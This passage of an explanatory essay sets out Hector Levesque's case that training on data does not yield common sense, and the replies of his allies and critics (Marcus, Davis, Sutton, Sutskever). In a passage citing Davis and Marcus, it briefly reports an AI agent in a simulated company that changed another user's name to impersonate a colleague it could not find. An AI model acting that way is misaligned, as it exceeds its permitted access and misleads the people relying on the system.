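# Hector Levesque's case that learning from data does not yield understanding, and his critics

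## What Levesque means by understanding

Hector Levesque is a Canadian computer scientist who argues that a program cannot acquire common sense just by learning from data. He and his co-author Ronald Brachman define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, experiential knowledge to achieve ordinary, practical goals. Levesque made most of this case before ChatGPT and similar systems existed, and their success has prompted active debate about it. The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis hold related views. Others expect larger models and more training to yield understanding without anything designed specifically to produce it. The two camps also disagree about what would count as evidence of understanding, and Levesque's position on this is easy to misread.

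Levesque earned all three of his degrees at the University of Toronto and worked there from 1984 until he retired in 2014, according to the university's *Biography of Hector Levesque*. His field is knowledge representation, the branch of AI that writes knowledge as symbols and uses explicit procedures to derive conclusions from them. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave him its Computers and Thought Award for young scientists in 1985 and its Award for Research Excellence in 2013. IJCAI (2013) cited his work on theories of belief, on robots that reason, and on keeping automated reasoning computationally manageable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, won the same research award in 2005.

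Knowledge representation belongs to symbolic AI. A programmer who wants a symbolic program to know that large things do not fit into small containers writes that as a rule in a formal language, and the program applies the rule step by step. In statistical learning, the programmer sets up a system with many adjustable numbers and fits them to examples until the outputs come out right, without anyone writing the rule. A language model is one such system, a neural network that learns to predict text and that its developers usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Symbolic methods dominated the early years of AI and neural networks dominate now, but Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that researchers have pursued both all along.

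### Doing X, and doing something X-ish

Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, separates the science of AI from its technology. Take some ability X, such as answering questions in English. Scientists want to know how anything physical, people included, can do X, while engineers want to know whether they can build something that does roughly X. Rough success may be enough for a company that sells a question-answering system, but it isn't enough for a scientist, because a good imitation may rest on what Levesque calls cheap tricks, shortcuts that give the right answer without the knowledge a person would use. Someone who takes such a system apart learns how the trick works, but not how people answer questions.

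Levesque wants to explain intelligent behaviour itself, including what it depends on and how anything could achieve it. Explaining a semblance of that behaviour is a different task. In the same paper, he rejects both the idea that intelligence is just a bag of tricks and the philosophers' complaint that a behavioural account of intelligence is too weak.

Levesque discusses understanding without first defining it. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he groups knowing a language, understanding what someone says and being intelligent together as "mental qualities", and asks when outward behaviour entitles us to credit anyone with them. He answers by arguing against the philosopher John Searle.

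### The Summation Room

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that if we cannot tell a machine from a person in unrestricted typed conversation, we should be prepared to say that it thinks. Searle replied in 1980 with the Chinese Room. He imagines himself in a room with a large rulebook. People pass in messages in Chinese, which he cannot read. He copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back, and the people outside take him for a native speaker. He concludes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts it, that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding.

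Many computer scientists reply that Searle does not know Chinese, but the system made up of Searle and the book does. Searle named this the Systems Reply. He answered that if he memorised the book and threw it away, only he would be left, and he would converse in Chinese while still not knowing a word of it.

Levesque attacks this last move. Whether a person who memorises the book ends up knowing Chinese depends on the book. Someone who memorised a thick Chinese-English manual, with instructions to translate the message, think of a reply and translate it back, would learn Chinese. Such a manual would be no use to AI, since it relies on the English the reader already has. Searle needs a book that someone could memorise and use flawlessly without learning Chinese, and Levesque claims that no such book exists. He cannot prove this directly, because nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese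 would look like, so he changes the task to one where he can write the book himself.

Levesque imagines a person who does not know how to add. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty numbers of ten digits each, and the person must pass back the sum, using a book. The first book Levesque considers, Book A, has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person finds the chapter that matches the first number, then the section that matches the second, and so on, and copies out the number printed at the last level. Levesque grants that this person is not adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer. Memorising Book A would not change that, so Searle seems to be right so far.

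But Book A cannot exist. There are 10^10 possible entries for each of the twenty numbers, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 answers. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10^100 (the usual estimate is nearer 10^80). A partial table does not help. If it had room for 10^20 answers, about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, the chance that it contained a random list would be one in 10^180.

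Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits on one page. The first routine uses the table to add one digit to a three-digit number. The second applies that routine down a column of twenty digits. The third works through the ten columns from right to left, writes down the final digit of each column's total and carries the rest into the next column. This is close to what children learn at school, and Levesque holds that a person who memorises it has learned to add. The person may not realise this, just as Bob can know how to speak Alice's first language, French, without knowing that it is her first language.

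Levesque considers whether a more devious book could produce the sums without addition. He bars calculators and phone calls but allows memory aids, even enormous ones. Suppose a device stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, all 10^20 of them, and the person uses it to work down the list one number at a time. He counts this as addition too, in base ten billion instead of base ten. So Book A fails for him because it lacks general competence, not because its table is too large. It can never go beyond the lists it was printed for, whereas the pamphlet could handle lists of any length with perhaps one more page. A narrow enough task can still be faked. If the task were only ever to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could read the answer off the device in one step, and Levesque would not say that this person knew how to add.

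Levesque then returns to the Chinese example and argues that the burden of proof is on Searle. He sees no reason to suppose that anyone could fake an open-ended conversation if nobody can fake a twelve-digit reply to a 200-digit message.

This argument against lookup tables is very hard to resist, and others have made it independently of the adding room. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that a table for conversations of limited length would be finite, but its size would grow exponentially with the length. The step from addition to Chinese is less secure, though.

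Levesque can describe real addition as taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and combining the results. Nobody has a comparable account of conversation, which, unlike addition, tolerates vague answers. The atom-counting argument rules out a complete table of answers, but not a system that stores many fragments and combines them into plausible replies. Levesque admits that we can only speak vaguely about the book for Chinese.

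Levesque sides with Turing over Searle, concluding that "Turing is right". He holds that behaviour is the real issue, and that the right behaviour over a large enough range is good evidence of understanding because simpler explanations can no longer account for it.

Defenders of language models can also use this premise, though Levesque was not discussing such models in 2009, so this is an inference from his argument. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries. A model with a trillion (10^12) adjustable numbers is far too small to contain such a table, so it must answer new questions some other way. Choi also proposes that a system knows a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of independent outputs it can produce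 grows without bound, a standard that neural networks can in principle meet.

Levesque barred the person in the room from phoning a friend, and a sceptic could reply that a model full of other people's sentences may be more like the telephone than the pamphlet. A model might also be partly a lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as a serious possibility and gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. On Levesque's terms, the way to settle the question is to test the system well outside anything it could have stored, as asking for 13 × 12 would test the table.

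### A test with no room for small talk

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that conversation, as Turing proposed it, is a poor test of understanding. It requires deception, because to pass, a machine must make up personal details such as its height and who its parents are. People are also very forgiving about what counts as conversation. In the 1960s the program ELIZA persuaded some users that they were talking to a psychiatrist, though it did little more than encourage them to go on talking. At the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test with five-minute conversations, the transcripts had many puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts but few straight answers to questions. Two judges could also read the same transcript and disagree. Language models have by some accounts now passed the Turing test, but Rapaport argues that a friendly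 judge may pass a system that an expert, probing hard, would fail.

Levesque presented his alternative alone in 2011, and the 2012 paper expands it. Here is the best-known example:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small."

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or short phrase. Each sentence mentions two parties and contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, and the contestant has to say which one it refers to. Replacing the "special" word or phrase with its alternate changes the right answer. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published an example in which town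 councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

The switch is meant to prevent shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun nearest the pronoun, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Word statistics should not help much either, since "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts. Levesque and his coauthors claim that to do better than guess, a contestant must work out what is going on: something failed to fit, so one object was too large for the other. They say that using background knowledge this way is what we informally call thinking, which is probably as close as Levesque comes in these papers to saying what understanding is.

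Levesque and colleagues set three rules for a good schema. People should find the answer so easily that they hardly notice the ambiguity. Simple facts about which words go together should not give it away. And the schema should be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text will reliably find the answer. They show that these rules are easy to break. If women stop taking pills because "they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, and a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast", the link between racecars and speed is a strong hint, so they replace the racecar with a delivery truck. Other schemas are too hard. If Frank was pleased when Bill said that "he" had won, either man could be the winner.

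The contestant sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random from a collection kept secret, and picks one of two answers. No expert has to judge the result. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque adds a scoring rule that penalises guessing:

score = max(0, N − k · Wrong) / N

N is the number of questions, Wrong the number of wrong answers and k the size of the penalty. With N = 25 and k = 5, two errors give (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6, three give 0.4, and five, which is 80 per cent correct, give zero. A program that flips a coin would also score zero, as would the best result in the first round of the contest, which was 58 per cent according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

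This strictness makes sense if the aim is to detect understanding, since people hardly ever get these questions wrong. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a general definition that is similarly strict. A system understands a subject if its average score over the whole range of questions is high (0.7, say) and the probability of a ridiculous answer is tiny (below 0.001, say). They judged that the language models of the time failed this standard in all but very narrow subjects. They take understanding to consist of answering well, whereas Levesque needs the further argument that no simpler method could produce the answers.

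That argument is much weaker for Winograd schemas than for sums. It is strong for the adding room because there are 10^200 possible inputs and the answer has twelve digits. A schema question has only two possible answers, and Levesque and his co-authors estimated that about a hundred schemas could be written in one or two weeks. Counting atoms therefore can't show that a shortcut is impossible. The argument for schemas depends instead on the assumption that the questions are Google-proof, which is a guess about what statistics can extract from text.

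The authors thought explicit knowledge and reasoning were the most likely route to success, but said that if statistical methods over large bodies of text worked better, "so be it". They added that a system using statistics alone, with no knowledge of the world and no simulated reasoning, would not be in the spirit of the test. They did not explain how an examiner who sees only the answers could tell whether a system worked that way.

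## Levesque's case that training on data is not enough

In *On Our Best Behaviour*, a 2013 lecture published the next year, Levesque asks whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has considered this before, but most people can work out that a crocodile's legs are too short to get it over the high hedges. A program can also answer no if it treats anything it has no record of as false, because it has no record of a crocodile running a steeplechase. Levesque considers this a cheap trick. It fails for gazelles, which could probably clear the hedges even if nobody has ever reported one doing so.

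Computer scientists call this trick the closed-world assumption, and databases rely on it: if a timetable lists no Sunday flight to Oslo, the program answers that there isn't one. So a program with hand-written rules can use it too. The worry about statistical learning is that training strengthens whatever fits the examples, and a trick may fit them very well. For example, *The KITMUS Test* (2022) reports that models trained on a general collection of texts did badly on pronoun questions written without the usual surface cues. This suggests that the models had been relying on those cues.

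Trained systems may still have more than tricks. To find out, an examiner has to ask whether a gazelle could run a steeplechase, as well as whether a crocodile could.

### A table made of XYZZY

Levesque's next argument in the same paper concerns background knowledge. He starts from a Winograd schema in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of some material. If the material is steel, "it" is the ball, and if it is styrofoam, "it" is the table. Levesque then replaces the material with "XYZZY", a word the reader doesn't know, so the reader can only guess what "it" refers to. He adds that XYZZY is a trademarked product, that it is usually white, that it is 98 per cent air, and that a Swedish inventor discovered it. Only the fact about air helps, because something that is nearly all air is too flimsy to stop a heavy ball, so the table must have been made of it.

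The sentence stays the same throughout and only the reader's knowledge changes, so Levesque seems right that the answer depends on knowledge the reader can call on when the question comes. He also adopts what the philosopher of computing Brian Smith called the knowledge representation hypothesis. As Marshall explains it in *Back To The Real AI*, a review of Levesque's 2017 book, an intelligent system contains symbolic structures that an outsider can read as propositions the system believes, and the system's behaviour results from operations on those structures. The XYZZY example supports the idea that knowledge affects behaviour, but not the idea that the knowledge is stored as readable symbols.

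Researchers can run something close to this experiment on language models, which have no hand-built knowledge base. One version of *The KITMUS Test* supplied facts about fictional occupations only with the question itself. A model trained on such questions beat chance when the made-up facts were expressed in ordinary words, but it could not use facts expressed in invented strings of letters. Newer models do better with invented words. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers made up verbs and wrote sentences that indicated whether each verb meant handing something over or moving along with something. GPT-5.4 and two other models classified all 20 verbs of each kind correctly. Choosing between two labels is easier than working out that a table made mostly of air will break. Still, the models used information about words that could not have been in their training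 data, as the reader does on learning about XYZZY.

Levesque could reply that such a model might contain symbolic structures that nobody has found, and his own remarks about brains make this hard to rule out. Marshall reports that he compared the brain to a compiled computer program. A compiler translates readable source code into object code for the machine to run, and someone who has only the object code may be unable to recover the source. Many components may together represent one number, and a single component may help to represent several. Levesque used this to argue that mapping the brain will not by itself explain thought. By the same reasoning, a failure to find sentence-like structures among a network's numbers would not show that the network has no knowledge. The knowledge representation hypothesis is therefore difficult to test on any system that was not built to be readable.

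### The long tail

Levesque makes a more general argument about learning from examples in his 2017 book. The magazine Nautilus excerpted the argument as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He calls a distribution of events long-tailed if it includes events that are each extremely rare but together matter a great deal. An engineer who deals with the common cases first and then the slightly less common ones may never get to the rare ones.

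Levesque imagines someone who has to estimate the average of a trillion numbers by drawing from them at random. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. The first five average 12, and all ten average 100. The running average then stays near 100 until, after about 1,000 draws, a value of 1 million lifts it to roughly 1,000. Values of that size continue to appear about once in every thousand draws, so the average settles. After a million draws, a value of 10 billion raises the average to about 10,000, where it stays for a billion draws. The next number is 100 trillion, which raises the average to about 100,000.

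The average keeps climbing because each new kind of outlier is a thousand times rarer than the last but ten thousand times larger, so it adds ten times as much:

| How often the number appears | Size of the number | Amount it adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Once in 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| Once in 1 billion | 100 trillion | 100,000 |

Levesque argues that a long period of stability does not guarantee that the largest numbers have been seen. After a billion draws, there is still about a 37 per cent chance of not having drawn any of them, even though they account for most of the total.

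Levesque supposes that the numbers are yearly deaths from a new technology, meant to replace one that kills 36,000 people a year (roughly the American road toll in 2012). In 99.9 per cent of simulated years, the new technology kills far fewer than 10,000 people. The average of 10,000 also looks like an improvement, but the last outlier raises it to 100,000. Levesque admits that nothing can kill 100 trillion people and asks the reader to overlook this, but the jump to 100,000 depends on that impossible toll. If deaths cannot exceed a world population of about 8 billion, the rarest outcome adds only 8 to the average, which stays near 9,000. The person who stopped at a billion draws would have been right. The one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is still reason enough to refuse the technology.

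This is sound as an argument about sampling. At the end of Nautilus's excerpt, Levesque concludes that someone whose expertise all comes from sampling may never see the rare events that matter. But failing to see an event is different from failing to cope with it. In the imaginary collection, nothing about the small numbers hints that the large ones exist, so a person with common sense who drew a billion numbers would get the average just as wrong as a machine would.

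Marshall describes one of Levesque's real-world examples, a driver caught in a white-out, when snow hides everything outside the car. Normal driving habits become dangerous, so the driver falls back on knowledge, perhaps slowing down and remembering a news story about someone in the same position. Levesque infers that a "completely new mechanism" is at work, which more training on ordinary driving would not have produced. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman recounts another of Levesque's examples, in which a squirrel comes to the side of the road holding a thimble. A driver who has never seen this, and never will again, knows at once that it is harmless and carries on.

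The squirrel is new only as a combination of familiar things. The driver already knows about squirrels and thimbles, and knows that small objects don't threaten cars. A system that had learned these things from examples could use them in the same way, provided it had learned something more general than a list of cases. Only experiments can settle whether training produces that kind of generality. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, provided some early evidence. According to *Imitating Imitation*, it answered 94.2 per cent of 2,000 three-digit subtraction questions correctly, although its developers found only 2 of the 2,000 in its training data together with an answer. It could not have looked the answers up, but it did worse with longer numbers, so it had not fully mastered the procedure that children learn. Subtraction also follows one simple rule, which makes it much easier to generalise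 than driving. Still, the result shows that a learner can be right about cases missing from its sample, so the long-tail argument needs a further reason to think that this ability will stop short of common sense.

Levesque also distinguishes learning from experience from learning through language. People learn that lemons are yellow by seeing them, but most learn that bears hibernate by reading or being told. Someone with a new canary reads a manual, since learning by trial and error would be cruel to the bird. When he wrote this, machine learning mostly meant finding patterns in things like pictures of cats, and he said that learning to read by yourself was a very different task. A model that learns from text is still sampling, but it samples what people have written down, including reports of white-outs that most drivers never encounter. Events that no one has described would remain a problem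 for it.

### The alternative and its difficulties

Levesque wants to return to a proposal that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made in 1958. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it can work out a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it. The XYZZY question tests exactly this ability. In Levesque's version, the program stores a large amount of knowledge in symbolic form and uses procedures to derive conclusions from it, including what to do next.

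In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque admits that this faces two hurdles. The first is that people get much of their knowledge through language but seem to need a great deal of knowledge before they can understand it, so a machine would have to know a lot before it could learn by reading. The second is that even a child's knowledge involves causes, exceptions, uncertainty and other people's beliefs, and reasoning about all of these by explicit symbolic methods seems to take far too much computation.

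By 2017 Levesque was, if anything, more open about how much remained unknown. According to Marshall's review, nobody knows what symbolic structures the system needs, or what processing would let them guide behaviour properly. Classical logic is a poor fit, partly because a single contradiction among the system's beliefs would let it derive any statement. Some useful conclusions also take too long to derive, and others are only reasonable assumptions, such as that a lemon hidden from view is yellow. Storing the knowledge in plain English would bring back the first hurdle, since the system would have to understand English to use it.

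A sceptic might think that Levesque is trying to revive symbolic AI, a failed programme in which he invested his career. Symbolic AI did not produce common sense despite decades of work. Levesque answers that his aim is scientific, to explain human intelligence. In a *Four Way Interview* about the 2017 book, he says that training on massive amounts of data reflects an "overly narrow view of intelligence", and that AI's founders set out to study much more of what people can do. This is a fair defence of the goal but a weaker defence of the method. The question may be worth asking even if symbolic AI cannot answer it, and the two hurdles Levesque describes could turn out to be fatal to that approach.

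In 2014, Levesque accused AI researchers of "serial silver bulletism", by which he meant that they keep believing they have found the one technique that will solve everything, while thinking their predecessors were naive to believe the same. His examples are automated theorem proving, expert systems, robots that react directly to their surroundings, and learning from big data. Theorem proving and expert systems belong to his own side of the field, so the charge is fairly even-handed. It is a good reason to be cautious about any method's promises, but it doesn't show whether the latest method will fail, since the earlier ones failed for reasons of their own.

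### From having facts to using them

Brachman and Levesque (2022) change the emphasis in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, arguing that even a vast number of commonsense facts would not amount to common sense. They mainly criticize their own tradition, particularly Cyc, a project that has been collecting such facts by hand since the 1980s. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense is not asking whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow. They compare logic-based systems to calculators for facts. A user chooses the inputs and presses the button, but an agent acting in the world has to decide for itself which knowledge is relevant and when to give up on a line of thought.

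Levesque had already moved in this direction by 2019, when he said in Furbach (2019), *Interview with Professor Hector Levesque, University of Toronto*, that AI researchers pay too much attention to the knowledge a system needs and too little to the procedures for using it. The 2022 paper develops this into an account of when people use common sense. People spend much of the day on routines that need little thought. When something unusual interrupts a routine, they first turn to common sense, using past experience to find a quick and plausible explanation or a next step. They turn to slower analysis only if that fails.

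Their book *Machines Like Us*, also from 2022, illustrates this with a self-driving car that stops at a traffic light stuck on red. In Penguin Random House's summary, the car "just sits there" because none of its driving skills apply. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, describes what a sensible driver would do. After five minutes, the driver may suspect that the light is broken, make a U-turn and cross at the next junction. If it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, a parade is the likelier explanation, and the driver then needs to find a route around it or go to a different shop.

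Kautz thinks the book's reasoning methods cannot provide this. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, so the driver needs a consistent way to pick the most likely one, which means reasoning with probabilities. Suppose that broken lights at this junction are ten times as common as parades, but that a driver is 200 times as likely to hear a band if there is a parade as if the lights are broken. Hearing a band then changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of broken lights to 20 to 1 in favour of a parade. Without probabilities, programmers would have to write a rule to break every tie between explanations in every situation, and Kautz says earlier attempts failed because they needed far too many such rules.

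This is a serious objection to the book's algorithms, but a weaker one to Levesque's general position. In the *Four Way Interview* he had said it was clear "to all but diehards" that AI would need both logical and probabilistic knowledge. Kautz also points out that Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities as a graph, are a form of knowledge representation. Researchers can fit these networks to data, so accepting Kautz's objection makes the distinction between representing knowledge and learning it less sharp.

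Brachman and Levesque concede more to learning. They write that people get most of the basis for their common sense from experience, and they ask what a machine designed to learn general knowledge of the kind found in Cyc would look like. They complain that machine learning has concentrated on classifying inputs and making predictions. They also want an autonomous system to give reasons for its actions and to take advice, so that a passenger could tell the car that this light often sticks. They believe that nobody should deploy an autonomous system without common sense. These demands concern what a system can do, and a trained system could in principle meet them.

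### How strong the claim is

Levesque made his most careful statement to Furbach in 2019. He said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, does a "terrific job" of matching and even surpassing some human cognitive skills, but that "in my opinion" commonsense reasoning is not one of them. He was judging the systems of the time. He was similarly modest about his own side, calling logic too simplistic to account for the limits of human reasoning, and he was not at all confident that people would use the Winograd Schema Challenge to make real progress.

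*Machines Like Us* makes a stronger claim. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022), Brachman and Levesque say that predicting the future just by absorbing the past "won't cut it", however much brute force goes into it. Their reason is again the long tail, so the claim is only as good as that argument. They also say that there is so far no alternative to the knowledge representation hypothesis as a basis for common sense in AI, an argument that would lose force if an alternative appeared. Brachman told TechTalks that their proposal was a hypothesis that could be disproved. Levesque treats the knowledge representation hypothesis in much the same way in the 2017 book, and Marshall describes it as a working hypothesis. Levesque does not offer a proof in these works that learning from data cannot produce common sense.

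Levesque has said little in public about the language models that came afterwards. Brachman has discussed ChatGPT, including its failure to give the gender of the first female president, but those remarks are his alone. TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, written after the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its fleet in late 2023, quotes Levesque and describes both men as cautiously excited about language models. Levesque complains that no one understands much about how these systems arrive at particular answers. He wants systems "built to have reasons for what they do", and says we don't have them yet.

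He adds that knowing the right principles and reciting them when asked will not be enough, because the principles have to guide what a system does. This restates the second half of the knowledge representation hypothesis without mentioning symbols. It also fits his view that behaviour is the real issue, since an examiner can compare what a system says it should do with what it then does.

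## Marcus and Davis, and the scaling optimists who disagree

Levesque's lecture reached a wider public through Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is now professor emeritus at New York University. In *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (2013), an article for The New Yorker, Marcus called the lecture "terrific" and opened with a variant of Levesque's crocodile question, asking whether an alligator can run the hundred-metre hurdles. Google returned pages about the Florida Gators track team. Marcus wrote that Levesque had in effect "called on his colleagues to stop bluffing", in a passage that Appel (2013) reprinted in *How To Boost Artificial Intelligence's IQ?* He also recommended the Winograd schemas as a test much harder to game than Turing's, and mentioned that he collaborated with one of their designers, Ernest Davis.

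Davis is a computer scientist at the same university who wrote a textbook on representing commonsense knowledge in 1990. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), he hoped that the contest would help researchers see past "the false promise and limitations of corpus-based learning", meaning learning from large collections of text, and return to commonsense reasoning. He also worried that a program might find a trick that worked only on schemas, so he proposed a test made up half of schemas and half of hard pronouns from ordinary writing. A program with a trick for one half would have to guess at the other and score about 75 per cent, so he suggested a pass mark of around 85.

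Davis said that a purely statistical program that could handle hard pronouns in general would deserve the prize, though he would be disappointed. He thought this extremely unlikely, and added that if statistics were enough for pronouns, he "would be ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally". Statistical systems beat the challenge four years later, but Davis did not change his mind. Optimists can fairly hold him to the remark, though he had pointed out in the same note that schemas test rather shallow knowledge. He said it was easy to write a schema that depends on big and small, but he had found it impossible to write one that depends on a sophisticated understanding of shape.

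### The wallet and the grape juice

Marcus and Davis made their joint case in a 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*. One chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), discusses a scene from a children's novel in which a boy asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost a wallet, and Mr Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket. Readers understand why because they know, without the novelist telling them, that people keep wallets in pockets, can drop things without noticing, and can feel from outside whether a pocket is empty. The example applies Levesque's point about background knowledge to a story instead of a sentence. When Marcus and Davis gave the scene to a leading model in November 2018, it answered two of four simple questions correctly and named Mr Thompson as the person who found the wallet.

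In 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator* describes the results. In one prompt, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. A table saw is fixed to a bench and cannot cut a standing door. In a third, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his expensive bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed him in.

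Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to other words and nothing about the world. They think it wrote "You are now dead" because phrases like that often follow phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it". This is a guess, since they couldn't look inside the model. It may also be too harsh, because GPT-3 was trained to continue text, not to give advice, and a passage in which someone accidentally adds something to a drink, can't smell it and drinks it anyway sounds like the start of a poisoning story. That defence doesn't apply to the table saw example.

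Marcus and Davis also expected the objection that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and failed only because of the first wording. When they reworded the juice question to ask whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, GPT-3 chose "safe". They reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. With only two options, a model guessing at random would also be right half the time. Even if GPT-3 did have the knowledge, it failed to use it the first time, so it would still lack common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it.

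In January 2025, Davis and Marcus reached the same conclusion with new examples in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*. Like Levesque, whom they do not name, they begin with John McCarthy. They consider three shortcuts to common sense and reject them all. One is physical simulation, of the kind video games use, which works only when the task is prediction, someone has an accurate model and accurate measurements, and a precise answer is useful. Another is video generation. Systems such as OpenAI's Sora make clips that look good at a glance but get details wrong, such as how a person blows out a candle.

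Scaling optimists still hope that common sense will emerge in language models from enough data. Davis and Marcus admit that newer models no longer make GPT-3's particular mistakes, but Davis had found others. One OpenAI model gave answers that implied an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Davis and Marcus also predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well without major progress in common sense. Their favourite example was an agent in a simulated company that could not find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

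### Where Marcus and Davis part from Levesque

Levesque wants to know how anything could behave intelligently, with people as one case, while Marcus argues from people specifically. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* Marcus urges AI researchers to study human beings "to understand how they do it better". Simanaitis (2025) reports in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* that Marcus used his *New York Times* essay of September 2025 to call for proper world models, different tools for different problems, and "core knowledge" in place of learning everything from scratch. Psychologists use "core knowledge" for the ideas about objects, places, numbers and other people that infants seem to have from the start. Levesque puts more weight on what people are told or read later.

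Marcus also wants hybrids. He argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that other techniques must supplement neural networks, and in Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. Neural networks could still be used for what they do well. This gives symbols a smaller role than Levesque's hypothesis that symbolic beliefs drive intelligent behaviour as a whole, but Levesque has accepted that AI will need probabilities as well as logic, so their views are fairly close.

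Marcus and Davis differ more from Brachman and Levesque in the remedy they offer. Marcus and Davis's writing for the public is mostly a catalogue of AI's mistakes, whereas Brachman and Levesque spent much of their 2022 work on how to build the missing ability. But Marcus and Davis once published a detailed symbolic theory of how to reason about containers with incomplete information. They call it "hardly elegant" and say that it covers one small facet of the problem. Opponents could use that admission to argue that if two specialists need an elaborate theory to deal with boxes and bags, writing down the rest of common sense looks hopeless.

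### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, thinks building human knowledge into AI systems is hopeless. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers have repeatedly done this and found it helpful at first, and satisfying, but that progress then stalled and a general method that could use more computing power overtook them. In 1997 a chess machine that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the vocal tract.

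Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it improve every year relative to methods limited by what people can write down. He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents, which are close to the topics Davis has spent his career formalising. Sutton is criticising hand-built knowledge in general, and he names neither Davis nor Levesque.

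Levesque looked at much the same history and saw a series of overrated techniques. Sutton's pattern is more specific and so more useful, but it rests on a handful of cases, and in most of them success was easy to score, as it is in chess. Nobody has a comparably clear way to score common sense. The researchers who complained in 1997 that brute force "was not how people played chess" also had a reasonable objection if they wanted to explain how people play. Levesque shares that aim, and a better-performing machine does not by itself achieve it.

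Sutton is not enthusiastic about language models, although many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for scaling them up. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel objected that a model had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from experience. He was warmer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* in 2026, calling language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that had changed minds about language, an area where symbolic methods had long persisted. But he put fluent language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", and complained that the models stop learning once their developers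 release them.

Sutton and Marcus make a similar complaint, that language models lack a proper model of the world, but they recommend opposite solutions. Marcus wants people to build more human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton thinks language models already depend too heavily on human knowledge, because they learn from a finite supply of human writing.

### What it takes to predict a word

The most direct challenge to Levesque's thesis comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. His best-known example, repeated in *predicting the next word leads to real understanding*, is a detective novel. On the last page the detective is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. To get it right, the model must have followed the plot and weighed the clues. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 interview with Patel, he responded to the common view that a system trained to imitate people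 can at best match them. He said that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality that led someone to write it.

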